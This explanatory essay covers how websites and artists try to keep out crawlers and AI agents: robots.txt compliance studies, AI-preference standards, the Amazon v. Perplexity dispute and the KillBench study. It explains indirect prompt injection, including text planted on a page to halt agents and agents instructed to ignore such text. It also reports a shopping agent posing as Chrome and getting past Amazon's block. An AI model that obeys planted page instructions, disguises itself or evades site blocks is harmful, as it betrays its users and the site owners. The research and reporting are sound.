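Suppose she gains *g* = 20 from posting the picture and loses *L* = 100 if it is unprotected. Without a tool, she should keep it offline. If she believes the tool works 90% of the time, her expected loss is 10, which is less than her gain, so she posts it. If the tool actually works 10% of the time, her expected loss is 90, and she is on average 70 worse off than if she had never heard of it.

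Many artists have to post their work to find customers, so *g* might be 150 for them. They would post with or without the tool, so even one that works 10% of the time saves them 10 on average, minus the hours they spend on it. Glaze's developers are probably right that imperfect protection is better than none for a working illustrator. Their critics have a better case about people who would otherwise have kept their pictures private.

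False confidence is more dangerous for a protester than for an artist. A protester may wear a patterned shirt instead of staying home or covering her face. She can't test the shirt on the police department's software, and if it fails, she may not find out until officers come to her door. Even a shirt that works on the day may not protect her for long, because the police can keep the footage and run better software on it years later. An artist who uses Glaze can at least search for imitations of her work and stop relying on the tool if she finds them.

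## Do machines obey requests to keep out?

An artist who doesn't want to alter her pictures with Glaze or Nightshade can ask AI companies not to collect them. She would usually do this with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, the programs that download web pages. In tests, most of the big AI companies' training crawlers have honored these requests, but programs that hide who runs them mostly haven't. The companies disagree about whether a request applies when one of their users asked for the page.

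### A public list of pages to avoid

A website owner can put a file called robots.txt at a standard address on the site, listing the pages that each named crawler should avoid. A cooperative crawler reads this file first, looks for rules under its own name, uses the general rules if there are none, and skips the excluded pages. A crawler that never opens the file can still download those pages, because the server sends them to anyone who requests them.

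Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed the robots.txt convention in 1994, when a single badly written crawler could overload a server. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted a formal version only in 2022, as RFC 9309. By then site owners were also using the file to control who took their content, but it works less well for that. An owner has to know a crawler's name to single it out, and new crawlers appear all the time. The file is also public, so an owner who lists a private folder in it shows hostile visitors where to look.

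Many of the people with the most reason to use robots.txt don't know it exists. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, though most didn't trust AI companies to comply. Artists also often lack the technical means to add AI crawlers to the file.

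Large publishers are in a better position. Liu and colleagues tracked sites that had stayed popular for two years and found that more than 10% explicitly excluded AI crawlers after companies announced the crawlers' names. Some later lifted the ban, probably because they had sold the AI companies a license. A request to keep out can start a negotiation for a publisher with lawyers, but AI companies are unlikely to contact an illustrator with a portfolio page.

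### What the server logs show

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran the first large controlled test of whether bots obey robots.txt, at Duke University. They recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites between February 12 and March 29, 2025, and studied 130 bots that gave their names. On one busy site, they changed robots.txt every two weeks. They started with a file that allowed nearly everything, then asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. Next they asked all but eight bots, mostly from search engines, to visit only one section of the site, and finally asked the same bots to stay off the site altogether.

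Average compliance was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single section and 26% for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter requests. The totals fit that conclusion, but many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, and a bot that loaded only one page counted as complying with the delay request.

The researchers also tested the most common bots individually, with different results. Six slowed down significantly after the request to wait, while twelve complied significantly more after the full ban, so the stricter request seems to have changed the behavior of more bots.

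AI assistants, which fetch pages to answer users' questions, complied with the full ban every time, and crawlers that collect AI training data complied 77% of the time. Headless browsers, which run without a screen and are popular with scrapers who don't want to identify themselves, complied 1% of the time. In a smaller test on their own sites, Liu and colleagues got results for eight AI crawlers, and all but ByteDance's complied.

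| Crawler | Company | Compliance with the full ban (Kim and colleagues) | Complied in the smaller test (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 100% | Yes |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | Yes |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | Yes |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% | No result |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% | Yes |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% | No |

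The two studies disagree about Applebot, and the wording of the request may explain why. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows a file's rules for Google's crawler if the file has none for Applebot. The Duke file exempted Google's crawler and didn't mention Apple's. Applebot may therefore have followed that exemption, as Apple said it would, even though the university wanted to keep it out.

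A crawler can also miss a request because it doesn't check robots.txt. During the full ban, 15 of 47 bots never opened the file. On other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked it at least once a week. A site owner who bans a crawler today may therefore keep getting visits from it for some time.

Kim and colleagues also looked for impostors, because any program can claim to be Google's crawler. They found signs of impersonation for 18 bots, but impostors accounted for few visits. Only 33 of the 9,103 visits under the name Googlebot looked suspicious. The university was already filtering out some impostors, so other sites may see more.

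All of this evidence comes from one university, Duke, and the researchers could judge only bots that gave a recognizable name. A company that intends to ignore robots.txt has a good reason not to give one, so the rate of compliance among all scrapers is probably lower than the Duke figures.

### When a user asks for the page

A chatbot asked about today's news may load a web page to find the answer. OpenAI uses a separate program, ChatGPT-User, for these visits. In December 2025 the company removed its statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. OpenAI now says in its documentation that because users initiate these visits, robots.txt rules may not apply. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google says its programs of this type generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file, including the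 one that fetches pages for users.

OpenAI and Perplexity have a reasonable argument. Koster designed robots.txt for programs that roam the web by themselves, and someone who opens a page in an ordinary browser doesn't consult it. It would be strange for a rule about crawlers to stop a blind person from having an assistant read an article aloud.

But someone who reads a chatbot's summary may never visit the site, where she would have seen the advertisements and might have subscribed. The owner also can't check that a person actually requested the page. Liu and colleagues point out that some companies train their models on users' conversations, which can include text from pages an assistant has fetched, so the exception could also let pages into training data. The case for an exception is stronger when the user supplied the address than when the assistant picked the page.

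The policy change seems to have had a large effect. In the Duke test in early 2025, ChatGPT-User complied with the full ban every time. In the first half of 2026, it reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, according to figures from the company TollBit reported by PPC Land. ByteDance's and You.com's bots did so at about the same rate. About 15% of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified reached pages that European sites had asked them to avoid.

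TollBit sells content licensing and bot monitoring, so it benefits if publishers stop trusting robots.txt. It also counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, even if the operator never promised to stay away. Its figures therefore combine broken promises with openly announced exceptions. Obscure bots also look good in these figures because fewer sites have rules against them. For example, only 9% of European sites exclude Anthropic's user-requested fetcher, compared with 26% in North America.

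Asking crawlers to keep out can also hurt the site. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton which found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If a site asks both OpenAI's search crawler and its program for fetching pages at users' request to keep out, the search crawler obeys and the site disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, except as plain links. The other program may still visit.

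### The "keep off the grass" ruling

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, IGN and Mashable, sued OpenAI for using its articles. It alleged that it had used robots.txt files to tell GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to stay out, and that OpenAI reconfigured the crawler to ignore such files after employees found that complying hindered their work. Nobody has proved these allegations. The court assumed they were true to decide whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

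One of Ziff Davis's claims relied on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Encryption on a film is a typical example. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on December 15, 2025. Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding* quotes his comparison of robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which doesn't control access to a lawn. A crawler needs no key or password to get past the file, because it can simply disregard the request.

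Ziff Davis tried to save the claim by adding that reputable companies program their crawlers to obey. Three days later Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, rejected the amendment as futile. He reasoned that even on Ziff Davis's account, robots.txt has no effect unless the crawler's creator chooses to heed it.

Stein rejected the circumvention claim, but he did not rule that OpenAI had permission to copy the articles or that copying them was fair. Goldman, a law professor, adds that the decision doesn't settle whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass or as unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, although he expects scrapers to cite the decision in their favor. Computer-access law is also at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over a shopping agent.

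A "no trespassing" sign doesn't physically stop anybody, but someone who walks past it has a much harder time claiming that he thought he was welcome. A website owner's request to keep out can likewise have legal consequences without blocking access, if a legislature or court gives it some.

### Where a reservation has legal effect

European Union law gives some requests to keep out legal force through copyright. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to find patterns or other information, unless the rights holder expressly reserves the work. For content published online, one recognized way to do this is a machine-readable reservation. A company that wants to copy a reserved work for commercial mining needs permission or another legal exception. Research organizations and cultural institutions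 may still mine it for scientific research.

A crawler can ignore such a reservation as easily in the EU as in the United States, but in the EU the reservation gives the owner a copyright claim they would not otherwise have. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to follow sites' machine-readable preferences.

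Courts have disagreed about which requests count as machine-readable. A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued the nonprofit LAION for copying one of his pictures while it built a dataset. The photo agency's website banned automated copying, but in ordinary prose. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that this might be enough, since software can now read prose. An appeals court disagreed in December 2025, at least for the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy. A robots.txt file seems more likely to count as machine-readable, but it covers only the site where the owner puts it, so it doesn't apply to a painting that a fan reposts elsewhere.

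European law also doesn't solve the problem of proof. An artist may find GPTBot in her server logs, but the logs don't show what OpenAI did with the picture afterwards. If OpenAI got the picture from somebody else's copy, her logs may have no entry for it.

### The search for a standard

A website owner can use robots.txt to ask some crawlers to keep out and let others in, but usually can't use it to control what happens to a page after a crawler collects it. Many publishers want to appear in search results but stay out of AI training data. In January 2025 the IETF set up its AI Preferences working group to agree on a standard way to ask for this.

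The group thought it was almost finished by September 2025 and issued a last call, the final request for objections. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that several participants raised fundamental objections, including that AI is a technique and not a purpose. A publisher who forbade "AI" to stay out of a chatbot might accidentally also forbid translation, accessibility tools and search engines, which also use AI. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

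At an October 2025 meeting in Zürich, participants shifted their attention from what goes into an AI system to what comes out, as Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) explains. The new proposal had separate preferences for training a model, using a page in AI output, and search. But the category for AI output soon drew criticism. By March 2026 the group had removed many contentious terms and was aiming for a minimum viable product, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Some participants feared that publishers who refused AI training would vanish from search results, which would give search companies a lot of power over them.

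Progress stayed slow. Mark Nottingham, who opened the April meeting, said that the group needed to get more done between meetings (IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026)). By July, the companion draft on how to attach preferences to web pages had expired. In August, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) had only two categories, training and search.

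A third category, AI use, returned in September. In this latest draft, Keller and Thomson define the three as follows:

- AI training means using a file to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model.
- AI use means giving a generative model a file that the user did not directly provide.
- Search means selecting files and directing people to them, with a link to the original and without a summary.

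The group hasn't decided whether a user who gives an assistant a link has "directly" provided the page behind it. If so, a publisher who forbids AI use couldn't object under the standard when an assistant summarizes a page for a user who pasted in the link. A similar question divides OpenAI and Anthropic.

Keller and Thomson state that recipients of a preference don't have to follow it, and that preferences are not a security mechanism. A preference about use is also harder to check than an ordinary robots.txt rule, because a visit to a forbidden page leaves a trace in the server log, while training happens on the company's own computers.

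On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a shared signal for asking that a website's content not be used to train AI. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had proposed the signal in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A website owner could then make one request to all four companies instead of keeping up with the names of their crawlers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says the company aims to implement it in the coming months.

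Kelley's proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper thinks it may still become the standard in practice because of who supports it. She objects that it has no equivalent option for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market and could have made "search yes, training no" easy to express.

The companies are also handling the signal differently, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Google will apply it to grounding as well, where its Gemini models use web pages to answer a question. Microsoft will stop honoring two older opt-outs on March 1, 2027 (Rijo 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Owners who rely on them must switch to keep their protection, and an artist who set one years ago and misses the news may lose it without noticing.

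The IETF held its next general meeting in San Francisco from November 14 to 20. The September draft is still the latest version of the vocabulary, and it carries a warning that the working group has not reached consensus on it.

### Does a legal duty make the difference?

Two privacy signals offer a rough test. Unlike robots.txt, they go from a visitor's browser to a website. Do Not Track, which Firefox introduced in 2011, asked sites not to follow a person's activity around the web. No US law required sites to comply. A 2013 California law made them disclose how they responded to such signals, and many wrote in their privacy policies that they didn't respond. The web's main standards body closed its Do Not Track group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the signal, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

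Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, is a browser signal that a visitor does not want a site to sell or share their personal data. California's privacy law gives residents the right to refuse this, and state regulations require companies covered by the law to treat the signal as a valid refusal. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims by the state, including that it had ignored the signal. From January 2027, browser makers must build in such a signal for Californians.

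The earlier condition for deterring a prankster, *dF* > *g*, helps to explain the difference: the chance of getting caught times the penalty must exceed the gain. If getting caught also costs a company *R* in damaged reputation, it has a reason to comply when

*d*(*F* + *R*) > *g*

Companies that ignored Do Not Track usually faced no penalty (*F* was zero), and their customers' reaction did them little harm (*R* was small) because so many other companies ignored it too. Suppose a retailer gains $100,000 by ignoring Global Privacy Control. A penalty of $1.2 million deters it if the chance of getting caught (*d*) is above about 8%, even if its customers don't care. An investigator can raise *d* quite easily by visiting the site with the signal switched on and checking whether data still goes to advertising companies.

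But the two signals also differed in clarity. Companies and privacy advocates never agreed on what "track" meant, while California's statute defines selling and sharing. Microsoft switched Do Not Track on by default in 2012, which gave advertisers an excuse to say that it no longer reflected users' choices. More companies might have honored a clearer signal, even without a law. However, a Berlin court ruled in 2023 that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored Do Not Track, because the signal could be a valid objection under European privacy law. By then, hardly anyone was building systems to honor it.

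A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance either. In 2025 California's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for violations that included failing to honor such signals. Robots.txt worked fairly well for decades without any legal duty. Search companies gave up little by skipping a few pages, and they needed the goodwill of site owners, so *g* was low and *R* was high. The same formula fits the Duke results. A crawler that gives OpenAI's name is easy to catch, while the operator of an unnamed headless browser risks almost nothing.

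AI training has made ignoring requests more profitable, which strengthens the case for a legal duty. Liu and colleagues note that privacy signals grew out of clear consumer rights, and that creators don't yet have rules as clear. But a duty not to train on a page would be harder to enforce than Global Privacy Control, because *d* is low when violations happen out of sight. A law would probably need to set a penalty and give regulators access to training records.

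### A red cross for computers

The most serious request to keep out may be the red cross on the roof of a hospital. It shows pilots that the Geneva Conventions protect the building, though it can't stop a missile. Since 2020, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been working on a digital emblem that would mark the computers and networks of medical services and Red Cross organizations as protected in wartime. The IETF now has a working group on the technology.

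The emblem would mainly help prevent mistakes. A military unit planning a cyberattack often can't tell whether a server belongs to an army or a clinic, and malicious software that spreads by itself can reach hospitals its makers never thought about. Its makers could program it to look for the emblem and leave marked systems alone. An attacker who wants to hurt the Red Cross would ignore the mark. An emblem would not have stopped the breach the ICRC disclosed in January 2022, in which intruders broke into servers with data on more than 515,000 people, using tools made specifically for those servers.

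A crawler that fetches robots.txt appears in the server's log, which is useful to the owner. An emblem can't work this way, because a military unit won't check for one if checking warns the other side that an attack is coming. The ICRC's partners have therefore looked for ways to let attackers verify an emblem without revealing themselves.

Marking protected systems also makes them easier to find. Criminals who extort money from hospitals might use the emblems as a list of targets, just as an intruder might read robots.txt to find private folders. The ICRC has acknowledged this danger. Many hospitals are already easy to identify online, so the emblem may not add much to their risk, but a small clinic on an anonymous rented server could be safer without one.

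Armies might also put the emblem on their own computers. The physical Red Cross emblem was misused in 2008, when a member of a Colombian military team wore it during an operation to rescue hostages from guerrillas. The president apologized to the ICRC. Misusing the emblem is illegal, and it can be a war crime if someone uses it to deceive an enemy and causes death or serious injury. False emblems may harm hospitals most, because attackers who have been fooled once are less likely to trust the next emblem they see.

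Authentication would help with homemade forgeries. The ICRC's partners have proposed digital signatures that let an attacker check who issued an emblem and whether a recognized authority endorses it. But that authority may be one of the warring governments, and a signature can't show whether the government has put a real emblem on a military server.

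## Can a website owner stop an AI agent?

A website owner may be able to stop an AI agent by putting the right words on a page, because the agent, unlike a crawler, has to read the page to decide what to do next. Researchers have halted many misbehaving agents this way, but the same words also stopped most of the harmless ones. Amazon tried a technical block and then a lawsuit against one company's shopping agent. Amazon says the block lasted less than a day. An appeals court has rejected Amazon's main legal argument.

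### Text that makes an agent halt

An AI agent loads a page, passes the contents to its language model along with the user's instructions, and carries out whatever action the model picks, such as clicking a link. The model can't always distinguish the user's instructions from the contents of the page. Criminals exploit this weakness through indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or an email so that an agent does something its user never asked for.

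Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, use the same weakness to make a harmful agent stop. They call the text that does this an external kill switch, because the person who uses it needs no access to the model or the computers that run it. Anyone who controls what the agent reads can try it, including the owner of a small website. It is more like a stop command than the kill switches that developers and governments hold, since it affects only the agents that read it. But unlike a stop command, which the manufacturer builds in, it relies on a response that nobody designed the agents to have.

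The text can fail in two ways. In a delivery failure, the agent never reads the text, perhaps because it skips that page or cuts off the end of a long one. In a compliance failure, the agent reads the text and carries on. If the text reaches half of the agents that visit and halts 80% of those that read it, it stops 40% of visiting agents.

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, KillBench, that measures only whether agents obey a stop signal they have received. They placed the signal on the second page that each agent opened and made sure the agent's software passed it to the model. On a real website some agents would miss the signal, so KillBench's halt rates are the most an owner could expect from the same signals and agents.

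### How KillBench tests a signal

KillBench contains 550 harmful requests in eight scenarios. Five scenarios (bias, cybercrime, harassment, illegal activity and misinformation) come from an earlier benchmark, SafeArena. The researchers added collecting personal data, writing divisive content and scanning websites for security holes. Models often refuse an openly harmful request before opening a page, which would leave nothing to test. The researchers therefore reworded each of 55 direct requests in ten ways known to get around refusals. The agents worked on test websites, so no real person's data was at risk.

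Four kinds of agent received these requests:

- an ordinary agent that reads text
- an agent that also processes images of the page
- an agent with standing instructions to ignore any signal to halt
- an agent running on a model from which somebody had stripped the safety training

The first three each ran on four models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6), and the last ran on an altered version of Qwen3.5, making 13 combinations.

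The researchers tested each combination with four signals. The first was an order to stop, written by a person, and the second was a legal notice in plain prose that cited computer-crime laws. The third was a string of characters that a program had optimized against a smaller model. The fourth was the researchers' own signal, AutoGuard, which came from an automated search through 100 candidate texts. AutoGuard is meant to lead the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate, rather than simply ordering it to stop.

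Some agents refuse a request by themselves before they reach the signal, and counting those runs as failures would make the signal look worse than it is. Let *K* be the share of all runs in which the agent halts as soon as it reads the signal, and *R* the share in which it refuses earlier. The halt rate is then

*K*/(1 − *R*)

If 40 of 100 agents refuse a harmful task on their own and the signal halts 30 of the other 60, the halt rate is 50%. An agent that stops only after doing part of the task doesn't count as halted.

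### Which agents halted

The best result was 98.11%, for AutoGuard against the image-processing agent on Grok-4.3. The averages were much lower.

| Text on the page | Average halt rate, all 13 combinations | Share of all harmful requests halted, GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| Order to stop | 46.3% | 52.90% | 0.80% |
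| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Optimized string | 3.7% | 6.12% | 48.39% |

The handwritten order did almost as well as AutoGuard, so a site owner could get a similar halt rate without a research team. But when agents had standing instructions to ignore such signals, AutoGuard halted only 16.4% of them and the handwritten order 7.7%. People who intend harm can add such instructions, so the signals are least likely to stop their agents.

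The legal notice halted 73.45% of ordinary agents on GPT-5.2, but only 0.16% of agents on the model without safety training. Lee and colleagues think the notice works only on models trained to respect the law. It is therefore most effective where it is least needed, since GPT-5.2 refused most of the harmful requests even without a signal. AutoGuard still halted 39.47% of the agents without safety training, and the order halted 36.35%, so models without that training evidently still tend to follow text on a page.

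The model mattered more than the type of harm. Averaged over all four signals, the halt rate was 46.2% on GPT-5.2 and 8.9% on Gemma4, while across the eight scenarios it varied only from 26.4% to 34.9%. A site owner usually can't tell which model a visiting agent runs on, and so can't predict whether the signal will work.

### Harmless agents stop too

To measure selectivity, Lee and colleagues gave agents 250 harmless tasks on pages that carried the same signals. The agents completed 78.66% of the tasks with no signal and 22.00% with AutoGuard, which blocked the fewest harmless tasks of the signals that worked. The order to stop and the legal notice prevented nearly all harmless work, which is unsurprising for the order because it applies to any agent, whatever its task. The optimized string allowed more harmless tasks but stopped hardly any harmful ones.

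The damage on a real site depends on how many visiting agents are harmless. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the malicious share, but suppose that 10 of 1,000 visiting agents are malicious. AutoGuard halts 49.96% of the malicious agents, or about 5. Some of the other 5 may refuse on their own, and the rest carry on. Of the 990 legitimate agents, about 779 would finish their tasks without the signal and 218 would finish with it, so the site's visitors lose about 560 tasks, or 112 for every malicious agent halted.

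More generally, let *m* be the malicious share, *h* the share of malicious agents that the signal halts, and *w* the share of legitimate tasks it ruins. With *B* as the harm that a warranted stop prevents and *C* as the cost of a false stop, the signal is worth having if

*mhB* > (1 − *m*)*wC*

With the GPT-5.2 figures for AutoGuard, *B* has to be more than 112 times *C* if *m* is 1%, but only about 10 times *C* if *m* is 10%. A shop would probably lose money at 1%, because each false stop may be a lost sale. A site that holds medical records might accept either ratio.

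An owner can choose where to put the signal so that it ruins fewer legitimate tasks for each malicious agent it halts. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting it to pages where an agent could do the most damage, such as account settings, payments and bulk data downloads. Suppose 8 of the 10 malicious agents visit a bulk download page, but only 50 of the legitimate ones do. A signal on that page alone halts about 4 malicious agents and ruins about 28 legitimate tasks, or 7 for each malicious agent halted. The payment page is a worse choice for a shop, since every legitimate shopping agent has to go there.

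The researchers ran each test once, so the small gap between AutoGuard and the handwritten order may be chance. They tested harmless tasks only on GPT-5.2 because of cost, and models that respond less to signals may also lose fewer harmless tasks. They didn't check whether the agents that kept going did harm.

A more basic problem is that the signals depend on a security flaw, which is that agents can follow instructions planted in web pages (prompt injection). A shopper wants her agent to ignore such instructions, because a thief could use them to get her card number. Developers are working on defenses, but a defense that makes an agent ignore the thief may make it ignore the site owner too. Until the flaw is fixed, other people can also use it. On a site that publishes customer reviews, a malicious reviewer might be able to halt other people's shopping by putting such a signal in a review.

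### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) gives Amazon's account of how its dispute with Perplexity began. In late 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed, and agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant at work in customers' own accounts, where it identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the assistant, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

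IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* explains that Amazon had blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, the combination of technical traits that distinguishes one piece of software from another. This kind of block works only if the site can recognize the agent, and an update can change the agent's fingerprint. A signal in the page's text avoids this problem because it affects any agent that reads and obeys it.

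Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes Amazon's early victory. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. She concluded that a customer's permission to enter the account didn't override Amazon's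 refusal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order before it took effect.

On August 4 a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the panel had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out how the panel understood the process:

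1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant can't be the one accessing it, because it is a tool and "whoever" means a person. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

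Another reason for the panel's decision was that the CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The panel worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an assistant. It also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. For example, Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

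The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so it assesses Amazon's chances of winning but doesn't finally decide the case. It covers only the two anti-hacking laws, and the panel said that a more independent agent, or one that contacts a website more directly, might lead to a different result. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. That may be sound legal advice, but it has little to do with what bothers a site owner, because an agent that fills a shopping cart affects the shop the same way whether it runs on the customer's laptop or in a data center.

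Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, arguing that the decision weakened owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

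Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. It now accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is true and the statement was about how the servers communicate with Amazon, the contradiction could undermine the reasoning of the August decision.

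The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If those computers contact Amazon directly, Meta may find it harder than Perplexity did to argue that only the user is accessing the store.

### The shop's wishes and the shopper's

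Perplexity argues that a shopper's agent is an extension of the shopper. *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes a Perplexity blog post saying that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". The comparison with hired help has some force, because a shop that sells to a busy parent has little reason to care whether she or a helper fills the basket. Someone who can't easily use a mouse may also need the helper. But Comet's assistant sends pictures of the customer's account to an outside company, which a human helper doesn't normally do.

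Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should deal openly with restaurants and accept a refusal. It also points to reports that attackers could trick Comet into stealing its user's data. KillBench supports the general concern by showing how easily text on a page can change what an agent does. But the panel found Amazon's security evidence unconvincing, and a customer may reasonably feel entitled to risk her own data.

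Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Its advertising revenue last year was $68 billion, TechSpot reports, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never show its user an ad. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon is developing its own shopping agents. Its security concerns may still be valid, but these commercial interests are a good reason not to let Amazon alone decide which agents are safe.

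Goldman, the law professor who wrote about the robots.txt ruling, sees problems on both sides. In his comments in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, he says that owners need a legal right to exclude visitors to fend off hostile attacks, but will claim more than they need. If every website could set legally binding conditions on entry, people might break the law by accident by not checking them. But Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't support them.

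A website owner's right to exclude an agent should probably depend on what the agent does. An agent that makes one purchase for a customer puts about as much load on the shop as the customer would. An agent that copies every listing or opens hundreds of accounts does something no ordinary customer does, and the owner has a much stronger case for excluding it. The owner's size matters too. The public loses very little if an illustrator excludes all agents from her portfolio, but Amazon's decision affects millions of shoppers and the companies that want to compete for them.

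Contract law would protect Amazon much better than the illustrator. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms of service, and the panel said in a footnote that Amazon can still use those terms to regulate access. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn, as an example of how such claims can succeed. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. The illustrator's visitors usually haven't agreed to any terms, and she can't afford a lawsuit.

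Enforcing a contract may also mean acting against customers. Amazon could close the account of a shopper who sends an agent, which would hurt the shopper more than it would hurt Perplexity. Goldman also raises the possibility of legal claims against users. The decision that protected shoppers from criminal liability could therefore leave them as the easier target in a civil dispute.

### Would identification work better?

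Most programs that visit a website send a user-agent string, a short label that identifies them. If every AI agent sent an accurate one, an owner could admit some agents and block others without affecting human visitors. This would be far more selective than a signal that stops most agents that read it. But Ropes & Gray explains that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant. A company has little reason to label its agent if the label will get the agent blocked.

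A label is also easy to fake, as the impostors that used Google's name at Duke University showed. Authentication would make the agent prove who operates it, for example with a digital signature. Lee and colleagues describe their signals as a stopgap until websites can state their limits in machine-readable form over an authenticated channel and agents have to honor those limits. A shop could then let agents search and fill a basket but require the customer to approve the payment.

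Authentication would also help owners who still want to use a halting signal. Suppose 900 of the 990 legitimate agents in the earlier example can prove who operates them, and none of the 10 malicious ones can. If the owner shows AutoGuard only to visitors without proof, it still halts about 5 malicious agents but ruins about 51 legitimate tasks instead of 560. People browsing without an agent can ignore the text.

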